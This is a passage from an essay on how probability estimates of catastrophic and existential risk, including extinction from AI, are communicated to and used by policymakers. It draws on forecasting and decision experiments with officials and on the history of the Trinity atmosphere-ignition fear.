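Professionals disagree as well. Ho and colleagues compared the official vocabularies of American and British intelligence and found different ranges for every phrase. "Unlikely" meant 20–45% in the American vocabulary and 15–20% in the British one. They also asked 34 Canadian and 27 British intelligence analysts how well various probabilities fitted each phrase. The best fit for "remote chance" averaged 23% among the Canadians and 17% among the British, although the American vocabulary defines "remote" as 1–5% and the British one as under 10%. The answers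 varied widely, so a few very high ones probably raised both averages.

These vocabularies are particularly unsuitable for existential risk. The American one has no phrase for anything below 1%. The British "remote" covers both Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and his 1 in a billion for exploding stars. A minister told both dangers were remote would have no reason to spend more on one than the other.

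Ho and colleagues recommend printing a number or range beside the phrase, citing an earlier international study. Their own climate experiment tested only a separate table, so it shows that a table is not enough, but not how much better a number or range beside the phrase would work. Still, it is hard to see how someone could read "very unlikely (under 10%)" as 20%. Numbers can also be misread, since people may take "10%" to mean at least, at most or roughly 10%.

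### How much accuracy the words lose

A numerical probability is worth printing only if readers learn something from it that they would not learn from a verbal one. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence work, doubted that they do. He asked how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, other than in the analyst's greater conviction.

Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers worked with the Good Judgment Project, a team in forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The forecasts covered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The volunteers gave percentages, which the researchers rounded to see what would have happened if the volunteers had used a few broad categories instead.

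Suppose a forecaster gave an event a 95% chance. With three equal categories, the researchers replaced this with 83.3%, the middle of the top category. If the event happened, the change worsened her Brier score from 0.0025 to 0.028. If it didn't happen, her score improved from 0.90 to 0.69. Rounding can therefore help overconfident forecasters, and the researchers examined whether it helped or hurt overall.

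Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and the table gives the average percentage by which it worsened their Brier scores. The seven phrases are those the US Director of National Intelligence recommends. Three categories correspond to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and two correspond to reports that say only "we judge" that something is true.

| Forecasters | Seven official phrases | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
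|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained people working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The best forecasters lost by far the most accuracy. Their percentage losses were huge partly because their original scores were so good. Someone who gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, which is more than 150 times worse but still low. Ordinary forecasters lost less than 1% with the official phrases, so Lowenthal was nearly right about them.

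Superforecasters' percentages were informative, but only to a limited precision. Friedman and colleagues could sort a superforecaster's estimates into an average of about 11 categories, or roughly one for every nine percentage points, before finer distinctions stopped making a detectable difference. An hour's training in probability and working in a group both increased the number of useful categories, while education and numerical ability had little effect.

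The test assumes that every reader takes a phrase to mean the middle of its official range, which Ho and colleagues' experiments contradict. If a forecaster writes "remote" to mean 3%, and her reader takes it to mean 3%, the middle of the American range, no accuracy is lost. But if the reader takes it to mean 20%, as the analysts did on average, and the event doesn't happen, the reader's Brier score is 44 times worse than the forecaster's. With a good vocabulary, misreading could easily reduce accuracy more than rounding does.

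These results may not apply to risks over the next century. The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and none of the questions ran for many years. Rounding made forecasts less accurate at every time horizon the researchers checked, but that is little help in judging forecasts for 2100, whose results will come too late for anyone to learn from them and improve.

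The study also provides little evidence about very small probabilities. The lowest of seven equal categories runs from 0 to 14%, so it contains the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% for extinction from AI, as well as Ord's 10% for existential catastrophe from AI. Rounding would turn all three into about 7%. In the Good Judgment Project, rounding forecasts in this category worsened the median score by 32% for superforecasters but improved it by 0.5% for forecasters as a whole, perhaps because many people who said 1% or 2% were too confident. A precise small number is therefore more informative than a rounded one if it comes from a sufficiently skilled forecaster, but nobody can check who has that skill for extinction.

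Government officials may not do as well as the volunteers. Friedman, in *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think* (2025), analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty countries. He found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident, although two minutes of training helped.

These are good reasons not to trust the second digit of an extinction estimate, but they give little support for replacing the estimate with "remote". An adviser who thinks the risk is 1 in 1,000 may be badly wrong, but rounding her figure up to 7% would improve it only if she had underestimated the risk.

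### Probability and confidence

In 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, point out that this could have meant either that the analysts thought the claim 90% likely to be true, or that they thought it 60% likely and most of them agreed it was more likely true than false.

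Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore want analysts to report confidence separately from probability, and they divide it into three parts:

- **The quality of the evidence.** A doctor may tell a patient that she probably doesn't have a rare disease simply because few people do, or because she has passed a long series of tests. The probability could be the same, but the second judgement depends much less on what the doctor believed beforehand.
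- **The range of reasonable opinion.** Climate scientists who all use detailed simulations can still reach different answers, because they use different models. Good evidence doesn't guarantee agreement.
- **How far new information could move the estimate.** This depends on what anyone could learn before the decision, and on how much money and time the government is willing to spend.

The third part matters directly to an ideal decision-maker, who may investigate a doubtful estimate before acting on it. The first two matter for legitimacy, since many people think a government needs solid evidence or wide agreement before it harms or restricts anyone, but they have no direct role in standard decision theory. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to AI restrictions based on expert guesses is largely about these two parts.

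In this hypothetical case, the minister faces two hazards, each with a 1% chance of killing every American. The earlier break-even example valued that loss at $3,300 trillion. For each hazard, she can buy a programme that costs $165 billion and removes 1% of the risk. Each programme has an expected benefit of $330 billion, so both are worth buying if she must decide today.

For the first hazard, the 1% estimate comes from long records and further study is unlikely to change it, so the decision-maker should buy the programme now. The second hazard is a new technology. Her advisers think there is a 90% chance that it is harmless and a 10% chance that the risk is 10%, which also averages 1%. A year of tests would show which is true. If she waits, she will probably save $165 billion. If the tests show that the risk is 10%, she can still buy a programme worth $3,300 billion.

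Leaving aside the cost of the tests and any harm from delay, waiting raises her expected net benefit from $165 billion to about $314 billion. She should wait unless the delay would cost her more than 45% of the programme's benefit. (These figures are invented.)

Weak evidence is a reason to delay only if better evidence is expected. If no test could settle the matter, the evidence about the technology would be just as poor and opinion just as divided, but she should buy the programme now because she would gain nothing by waiting.

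In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a secret Syrian reactor was surely part of a weapons programme, but that he could report this only with low confidence because he couldn't find the programme's other parts. Bush decided against a strike. He had said his policy required an imminent threat, and analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material, so he lost little by waiting.

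In 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95%, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. When Obama asked why they differed, the deputy explained that the mistakes over Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. The agency had run out of ways to learn more, and the people in the compound might leave, so Obama ordered the raid, even though bin Laden's presence was less certain than the claim Bush had chosen not to act on.

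Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether people can use these distinctions. In one experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated all three parts of their confidence. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. In another, 223 national security officials read about decisions such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue, then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that leaders should gather more information first.

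| | Analysts disagree widely | Analysts mostly agree |
|---|---|---|
| More study could change the estimate | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| More study is unlikely to change it | 5.0 | 4.3 |

The officials were least willing to wait when the analysts mostly agreed and more study was unlikely to help. When the analysts disagreed, the officials wanted more information even after reading that it probably wouldn't change the estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this sensible, but for AI it could mean waiting indefinitely, because the concerned people and sceptics who debated the risk in 2023 expected that evidence emerging before 2030 would narrow their disagreement very little.

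### Whether a range costs the source trust

Advisers may be reluctant to state a wide range for fear of looking ignorant. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues gave 1,122 people a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only one figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or read that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

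| Average trust rating | Figure alone | Figure with range | Figure with verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

People who saw the range trusted the number slightly less, but the difference could have been due to chance. The verbal caveat reduced trust more, perhaps because readers could not tell how large an error it meant. In a second experiment, the caveat again reduced trust in the number, but not in the source.

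Those texts described present or past facts. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues studied Covid-19 figures in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). Their first study, of 10,519 people in 12 countries, included an estimate that 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source. In a further study of 2,309 people in Britain, adding a range to projections of future deaths had a similarly small effect. A small loss of trust in the number is not a problem, since readers should rely less on an uncertain figure.

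However, Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw a range for future Covid-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes research on environmental risks in which 25 to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

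The ranges in the main experiments were also narrow compared with the disagreement over AI. The top of the unemployment range was only 1.1 times the bottom, and the top of the Covid-19 range was 3.4 times the bottom. For the middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament, the top was 48 times the bottom. Kerr and colleagues caution that people may trust very wide ranges less. An adviser who gives one will probably lose some trust, but she could lose more by giving a single figure once the minister discovers how many experts reject it.

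### When estimates span several orders of magnitude

A wide range on its own is of little use for a decision. Suppose two ministers are told only that the risk lies between 0.01% and 10%. One might take the midpoint, about 5%, and the other might take the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 0.3%. Their estimates of the expected loss would then differ by a factor of 16. The ends of a range also depend heavily on whom the adviser asked, because a single extreme answer can widen the range tenfold.

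The evidence supports giving the minister numbers, including a range that shows where most of the estimates lie, and stating separately how strong the evidence is, how much informed people disagree, and whether research is likely to settle the question soon. For extinction from AI by 2100, an adviser could write: "The median estimate among AI experts in a 2022 tournament was 3%, and half of them gave estimates between 0.25% and 12%. The median among superforecasters was 0.38%. The evidence is weak, informed people disagree widely, and research in the next few years is unlikely to settle the question."

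The adviser could add a word such as "unlikely" for readers who dislike figures, as long as she keeps the figures beside it. She should avoid a vague caveat such as "these estimates are very uncertain", because it reduced trust more than a range did in the trust experiments and gives readers less information.

A minister considering the earlier $330 billion programme could see from this statement that the two medians, 3% and 0.38%, fall on opposite sides of her 1% threshold. If the adviser had written only "very unlikely", the phrase would have covered both, and she would not have known that her decision depended on which group she believed.

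## How officials respond to probabilities in experiments

A probability estimate doesn't help a minister who ignores it or draws the wrong conclusion from it, even if her adviser has stated the odds, the range and the strength of the evidence clearly. An ideally rational minister would respond the same way to "65%" as to a phrase she knew meant 65%. She would change her mind as much as new evidence justified, and she would pay about eight times as much to remove a 3% risk of a given disaster as to remove a 0.38% risk. Researchers have tested military officers, climate negotiators and aid officials on some of these skills. Numbers sometimes made these officials more cautious, but they were bad at estimating probabilities themselves and slow to accept other people's estimates.

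### Whether numbers encourage rash decisions

Critics often warn that putting a number on a guess makes it look scientific, so leaders act on it too readily. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this on 407 officials at two American military colleges in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Most were American officers at about the rank of colonel, and the rest were foreign officers and civilians from intelligence agencies and other departments.

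In one scenario, ISIS is holding three American aid workers, and analysts believe they have traced the hostages to a compound in Syria. The officials said how strongly they supported a rescue raid. They all read that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information, but some saw the estimates in words and others in numbers.

| Estimate | In words | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
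| The hostages are at the compound | Likely | 65% |
| If they are there, the raid brings them out alive | Very likely | 80% |
| ISIS wounds or kills American soldiers | Even chance | 50% |
| The raid wounds or kills innocent civilians | Unlikely | 35% |

At one college, 199 officials read this version. Contrary to what the critics predict, those who saw numbers supported the raid less, and were more willing to wait for more information, than those who saw words. On a seven-point scale, average support for the raid was 4.52 with numbers and 5.33 with words. Willingness to wait was 4.11 with numbers and 3.14 with words.

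The effect may not be general. The other 208 officials also read about a drone strike and about helping a foreign army fight insurgents, and the odds in each scenario could be good, middling or poor. Numerical odds lowered their support by only 0.10 points on average, which could easily be chance. Support clearly dropped in only one of the nine combinations, the hostage raid with middling odds. Nine independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about 37% of the time. But officials at the first college read this same version, so the effect in that version is probably real. Among 1,458 people recruited online, numerical odds lowered support by 0.45 points on average.

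One possible reason is that people given percentages can multiply them. The raid has a 0.65 × 0.80 = 52% chance of saving the hostages, and ISIS will almost certainly kill them if the raid fails. The raid's chances sound better when the two probabilities are described as "likely" and "very likely".

The version with numbers may also have described a worse raid than the version with words. Friedman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically took "likely" to mean 69%, "very likely" 85% and "unlikely" 16%. An official who read the words this way would put the chance of a rescue at 59% and the risk to civilians at 16%, less than half the 35% in the version with numbers. Even a perfectly rational person would then support the raid more strongly after reading the words. So the experiment can't show whether numbers affected people's caution or people misunderstood the words.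 Either explanation helps the defenders of numbers, since one of their main arguments is that words mislead.

Friedman and colleagues don't claim that the more cautious officials made better decisions, because leaders sometimes have to act on incomplete information. Caution could also raise or lower existential risk, since a minister who saw a probability might become less willing to permit a dangerous experiment, but also less willing to pay for an expensive protective programme. The results give little support to Narayanan and Kapoor's fear that unreliable probabilities will push governments into drastic restrictions, although none of the scenarios involved restricting anyone's freedom.

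### Officials' own estimates

The critics have a stronger case when officials must estimate probabilities themselves. The 208 officials also answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. The researchers converted all the answers to the same seven-point scale, so that neither group could gain from being more precise, and measured accuracy with Brier scores, where lower is better.

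The officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used phrases, although an ideal forecaster would be equally accurate in both formats. Their answers were also more extreme, averaging 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for the other group. This extra certainty accounted for their lower accuracy. The gap depends partly on the numbers assigned to the phrases, and fell to between 6% and 8% under two alternative sets. It also came mostly from the weakest participants. Among officials who scored better than the median, the format made no significant difference.

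Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 officials at four military colleges and found no meaningful difference between words and numbers. The officials were badly overconfident with both.

| What officials said about a statement | How often the statement was true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 90% | 57% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |

Officials answered 0% or 100% on 6,835 occasions, and more than a quarter of those answers were wrong. Their average Brier score was 0.280. Answering 50% to every question guarantees a score of 0.25, which is better than 68% of the officials did. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they had some relevant knowledge, but they lost the benefit of it by being overconfident.

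The training consisted of two minutes' reading about how overconfident earlier officials had been. Friedman gave it to a random group of 689 officials, who scored 0.274 on average (lower is better), against 0.291 for 643 officials without it. Nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. This is a good result for two minutes' reading, but the trained officials would still have done better, on average, by answering 50% to every question. Each official took only one survey, so Friedman could not test whether the improvement lasted.

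Friedman advises officials who think something unlikely to treat its probability as closer to 40% than to 10%. That is sensible for questions like his, where statements that officials rated at 10% were true about a third of the time. It would be absurd for extinction, because a minister who followed the advice would raise an estimate of 1% to about 40%. She would have no basis for choosing a better correction, because nobody knows how often similar estimates of extinction risk have proved right.

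Friedman also found that officials tend to believe whatever statement they are judging. He asked some of them for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such pairs, the two average answers added up to 110%, whereas a rational group's answers would add up to about 100%. The wording therefore raised a typical estimate by about five percentage points. If half a percentage point of this bias carried over to questions about extinction, it would more than double an estimate of 0.38%.

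Asking people for probabilities can also affect their later decisions. An ideal decision-maker would make the same choice whether or not somebody had first asked her for the odds, but Erev, Bornstein and Wallsten reported in *The Negative Effect of Probability Assessments on Decision Quality* that real people may not. According to Erev and Wallsten (1993), in *The Effect of Explicit Probabilities on Decision Weights*, the finding was that a request to judge probabilities "can bias subsequent decisions". They explored it with gambles on events in a video game, which are very different from the decisions ministers make.

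Still, this is a problem for the view that making a hidden opinion explicit can only improve a decision. The obvious remedy is to have trained forecasters make the estimates and give them to the minister. Defenders of numerical estimates could accept this, provided that she is willing to believe the forecasters.

### How far evidence moves officials

Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, in *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, tested whether policymakers adopt an expert forecast when they see one. They interviewed 217 people at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris, about half of them negotiators. Each person was first asked to assume that every country would keep its promises on emissions, and to estimate the probability that the world would warm by less than 2°C, by 2 to 3°C, by 3 to 4°C, or by more than 4°C by 2100. The researchers then showed them one possible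 path for emissions over the rest of the century and the warming that 30 climate models predicted for it, and asked for the four probabilities again, assuming that path.

The researchers thought that anyone who was not a climate scientist and had no private information about the models should have adopted the models' forecasts. Only 19% of the policymakers more or less did so. Another 61% moved towards the forecasts, and 18% didn't change any of their four answers.

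The researchers also measured the distance between each person's probabilities and the models' forecasts (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). The policymakers' average distance fell from 0.41 to 0.32, a drop of only a little over a fifth. The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 European business students who had trained for a simulated climate negotiation. The students began with similar opinions but moved further towards the models' forecasts.

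The policymakers may have been less stubborn than this suggests. Some may have doubted that emissions would follow the path, even though the researchers had told them to assume they would. Negotiators may also have been reluctant to depart from their governments' official positions. But the policymakers were more confident in their original estimates than the students were, and those who were more confident generally ended up further from the models.

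Only 18% of the policymakers gave four probabilities that added up to 100% the first time, and the researchers had to rescale the others' answers. Marking answers on a printed scale may have made exact totals harder to reach. Even so, many officials might need help before they could use their own probabilities in an expected-value calculation.

This experiment should partly reassure critics who worry that officials will give numbers too much weight. If policymakers moved only a fifth of the way toward the estimates of 30 climate models, they are unlikely to be overwhelmed by a philosopher's estimate of a 1 in 10 existential risk from AI. But their resistance also makes it less likely that a published estimate will correct a minister's private one.

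Moving a fifth of the way toward an expert's estimate is ambiguous when probabilities are small. Suppose a minister thinks the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1%, and an expert tells her it is 10%. If she closes 22% of the gap in percentage points, her new estimate is about 2.3%. If she thinks in multiples and closes 22% of the gap on a logarithmic scale, it is about 0.28%. The $330 billion programme in the earlier break-even example is worth funding only if the risk is above 1%, so she would approve it at 2.3% and reject it at 0.28%.

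The researchers also tested three charts of the forecasts. One showed only the average and the range that covered 90% of the models. Another added a dot for each model outside that range, and the last showed a dot for each of the 30 models. When policymakers could see every model, their answers for individual temperature ranges were more likely to move towards the forecasts. But this effect was not statistically significant on other measures, such as the overall distance from the forecasts, and the students did not show it.

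It would be easy to show a minister every expert's estimate of the risk from AI in the same way, but the effect might be different. Someone who sees that 30 climate models give similar estimates may gain confidence in them, while someone who sees that forecasters' estimates range from zero to more than 12% could just pick the one she prefers.

### Good news and uncertain news

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank that compared policymakers with researchers and with people who work on development projects. The policymakers expected development programmes to have better results than the other groups did, and were more certain of it, although they said they knew less about them. When participants saw the results of real evaluations, they changed their minds more in response to good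 news than to bad, and paid little attention to how precise each result was.

Vivalt, in *Variance neglect*, describes the failure to take enough account of precision. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2 to represent her uncertainty. A study then finds a rise of 6 points. If both uncertainties follow a normal distribution, she should weight each figure by one over the square of its uncertainty. For a precise study, with a standard error of 1, her new estimate should be

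(2/4 + 6/1) / (1/4 + 1/1) = 5.2.

For a vague one, with a standard error of 4, it should be

(2/4 + 6/16) / (1/4 + 1/16) = 2.8.

She should revise her estimate four times as much after the precise study as after the vague one. These figures are invented. Someone who ignored the difference in precision would revise their estimate by about the same amount after either study.

This weakens the case for using ranges to communicate doubt. A minister who reads "3%, with half of the experts between 0.25% and 12%" may remember only the 3%. The security officials in Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment did respond to written statements that analysts agreed and that more study was unlikely to help. An adviser should therefore give the range and explain in a sentence what it means.

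A minister who shared the preference for good news might accept the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI more readily than the experts' 3%, even if both groups had equally good evidence. But the bias may depend on how much people care about being right. *Belief updating*, a laboratory study of purely financial decisions, found no sign of the bias. And a minister who had staked her career on AI safety might welcome a high estimate of the risk.

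### Known and unknown odds

Estimates of existential risk are uncertain, and many people dislike betting on uncertain probabilities, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion. Berger and Bosetti's *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* tested for it in 80 policymakers from 49 countries, most of them negotiators, at the same Paris conference.

Each person imagined drawing a ball from an urn, and could win €50 by guessing whether it would be red or black. Before guessing, they chose between two urns or said that they had no preference. One was always an urn with 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The researchers compared it with three others:

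- **The coin-toss urn.** A fair coin decides whether all the balls are red or all are black.
- **The experts' urn.** Nobody knows what is in it. Two experts with excellent records have each given an opinion: one says that all the balls are red, and the other says that all are black.
- **The unknown urn.** It contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black.

An ideal decision-maker with no reason to favour either colour would be indifferent among all four. To see why, suppose that the unknown urn has *r* red balls and that she chooses her colour by tossing a coin. Her chance of winning is

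½ × *r*/100 + ½ × (100 − *r*)/100 = ½,

whatever *r* is. The same coin toss would give her even odds with the other urns.

| Urn compared with the 50–50 urn | Preferred the 50–50 urn | No preference | Preferred the other urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss urn | 30% | 51% | 19% |
| Experts' urn | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| Unknown urn | 57.5% | 27.5% | 15% |

Only 18% of the policymakers were indifferent in all three comparisons, as the ideal requires. Poor arithmetic can't fully explain the other responses. Of the 41 people who correctly rated the coin-toss urn as equal to the 50–50 urn, 22 still preferred the 50–50 urn to the unknown one. These 22 could apparently work out the odds when they knew how the urn had been filled, but avoided the bet when they didn't know. Of 189 university students who faced the same choices, 70% avoided the unknown urn.

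The experts' urn is the closest to the dispute over AI, in which some researchers put the risk near zero and others near 100%. About half of the policymakers disliked betting when the experts disagreed completely. The experiment doesn't show how strongly, because all the urns offered the same chance of winning and the policymakers lost nothing by choosing the 50–50 urn. They might have chosen differently if that urn had paid slightly less, say €49.

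Researchers also disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake. Some point out that it can lead people to avoid useful information. Others think it is reasonable to admit to not knowing enough to settle on one probability. A similar dispute is over whether a rational person may hold a range of probabilities instead of an exact one.

An ambiguity-averse government might spend more or less on protection, depending on what it was unsure about. Suppose a minister's advisers put the risk of catastrophe between 0.1% and 10%. She judges each option by its best and worst cases and gives the worst case 70% of the weight. She then acts as if the risk were 7.03% (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 0.1%), while someone who weighted both cases equally would act as if it were 5.05%. A programme that definitely removes 1% of the risk is therefore worth 39% more to her than to the other person. Berger and Bosetti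 likewise cite research in which ambiguity aversion justifies stricter climate policy.

But suppose, again with invented figures, that nobody knows how well the programme works, and it could equally well remove 2% of the risk or none. Someone who averaged the possibilities would value it as much as before. For the ambiguity-averse minister, the worst case is now a 10% risk and a programme that does nothing. The programme improves only her best case, from 0.1% to 0.098%, so it is now worth less than a hundredth as much to her. Measures against new dangers such as AI usually have uncertain effects, so ambiguity aversion could easily make even a very worried government neglect them.

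### Very small probabilities

Few people have any feeling for what one in a million means, though they have some for 65%. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman told ordinary people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant. A plant with ten times the chance of the same accident should be judged ten times as dangerous, but participants had trouble telling low probabilities apart unless they also received detailed comparisons, for example with the chance of dying in a car accident.

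Strong emotions make people even less sensitive to probability. The psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. Someone who would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance should pay roughly $693 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the medians were $1 and $18, which is much closer to a proportional increase.

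The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and hardly notice how likely it is. The prospect of extinction might cause it. A minister who pictures the end of humanity may feel much the same about a 0.38% chance as about a 3% chance, and perhaps about one in a million. She would then be vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, since a tiny chance of something terrible would frighten her almost as much as a large one. She would hardly be using the forecaster's estimate, so it wouldn't be misleading her.

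Psychologists have found that people tend to give rare events too much weight when they read the odds, but too little when they learn the odds from experience. A minister who reads that AI has a 1% chance of destroying humanity might therefore give the risk too much weight, or she might give it too little because all her experience is of a world that has carried on. It is hard to say which would influence her more.

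Comparisons seem the best remedy. Shulman and Thornley helpfully compare the risk of dying in a global catastrophe with that of dying in a car accident, and Ord's table similarly lists AI alongside asteroids and volcanoes. But comparisons can also push people towards a particular answer. They may have done so in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, where the public's estimates fell enormously after the institute added examples and changed the format. Comparisons are therefore safer for explaining an expert's estimate than for helping an official produce her own.

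Some decision-makers don't think in probabilities. *Decision Making without Likelihood Judgment* describes a field study by Zur Shapira, who observed that executives often imagine scenarios based on their own circumstances instead of estimating probabilities. It also cites the organisational theorist James March, who thought that people often follow whatever rule seems appropriate to their situation. An adviser could reach a minister who thinks this way by describing how a catastrophe might happen, but a vivid description is likely to make the minister neglect the probability. The adviser would do better to describe the scenario and then ask whether the minister would still pay for the programme if the risk were only 0.1%.

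### How far the results apply to extinction

None of the experiments with officials described here asked them to act on a probability below 1% or involved a risk to all of humanity. The lowest probability in the hostage raid scenario was 35%. The climate study's subject, the state of the world in 2100, was the closest to existential risk, but the study asked policymakers only what they believed, not what they would do. The experiments on very small probabilities tested ordinary people.

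Officials often resemble ordinary people in these experiments, so they may also struggle with tiny probabilities. Friedman's officials were about as overconfident as people recruited online, and both policymakers and students mostly avoided the urn with unknown odds. But the climate negotiators gave the models less weight than the business students did, and only the policymakers responded to the chart that showed every model. Research on how ministers will read an estimate of extinction risk should therefore test it on officials.

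Officials also have more time and help with real decisions than with surveys, and much better reasons to concentrate when lives are at stake. Friedman says his results measure officials' intuitions, and he thinks group discussion could either correct those intuitions or make them worse. The overconfidence he found may therefore be less severe in a finished government report, but an official who has to decide quickly will probably rely on intuition.

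A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could describe the $330 billion programme to several hundred officials and tell each one, at random, that the risk of catastrophe was 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Some would see only the number, some a phrase instead, and some the number with comparisons to familiar risks. Officials who accepted the assumptions of the break-even example and used the estimate correctly would oppose the programme at 0.1% and support it at 10%. If support hardly changed between those two figures, even with comparisons, better estimates would do little to improve officials' decisions. If support changed only when officials saw comparisons, governments would have good reason never to present such a number alone.

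## Past decisions that faced a chance of catastrophe

Officials who take part in experiments know that nobody will die if they choose badly. Four decisions show what happened to experts' probability estimates when the danger was real: the first atomic test in 1945, the American swine flu programme of 1976, the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, and the response to the asteroid 2024 YR4 in 2025. Only the atomic test raised the possibility of existential catastrophe. The other three cases show how estimates reach leaders, what gets lost on the way, and when a number changes what people do, but they don't show whether anyone can estimate the chance of extinction.

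### Trinity and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues at Berkeley that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the air lost it, the reaction could spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton later recalled that both men thought further experiments were needed to rule out the danger.

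Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, calculated that the bomb was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. But nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Wiescher and Langanke think the physicists could not rule it out before the Trinity test in July 1945.

The best-known calculation is in a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the test. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data, isn't sure that it follows exactly the reasoning physicists used before the test. The report compares the energy that fusion would add to the air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Where the three physicists were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption, such as that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as easily as their size allows. The calculated losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, but only by a factor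 of about 1.6 at the most dangerous temperature.

The temperature in question is about 100 billion degrees, whereas Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air or water around a bomb at about one million. He calculated that even at 20 million degrees, roughly the temperature at the centre of a star, the most likely reactions in water would fall short of sustaining themselves by a factor of at least 10^26.

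Neither margin is a probability. To estimate one, someone would have had to judge how likely it was that the physicists had missed something large enough to overturn the result. The 1946 report leaves open the distant possibility of "some other less simple mode of burning" and recommends more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

The famous probability comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. Buck writes that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million risk amounts to nearly 7,000 expected deaths.

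There are good reasons to distrust the figure. It appears in Buck's paraphrase 17 years after the events. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes Compton's recollection from a standard history. In it, Compton says it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, but he gives no number. Bethe denied in the 1970s that there had ever been such a probability, and said ignition was "simply impossible". In an interview published in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), he added that Compton had never seen the calculations. Writers have also changed the figure as they repeated it. Horgan gives it as one in three million, nine times lower than Buck's, and says it was Compton's condition for approving the Trinity test, whereas Buck described a condition for continuing the project.

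Teller's memory offers some support for Compton. In an interview for Web of Stories, he said that the physicists had begun with an "assurance of one in a million" and that later work reduced the chance to practically nothing. People on the project may have talked in such terms, but Teller was speaking long after Buck's article and may have meant only that the physicists were very sure. It is reasonable to believe that Compton wanted the risk to be tiny, but there is no good evidence that anyone calculated a probability just below a limit he had set in advance, though people now cite the episode as a model for AI companies.

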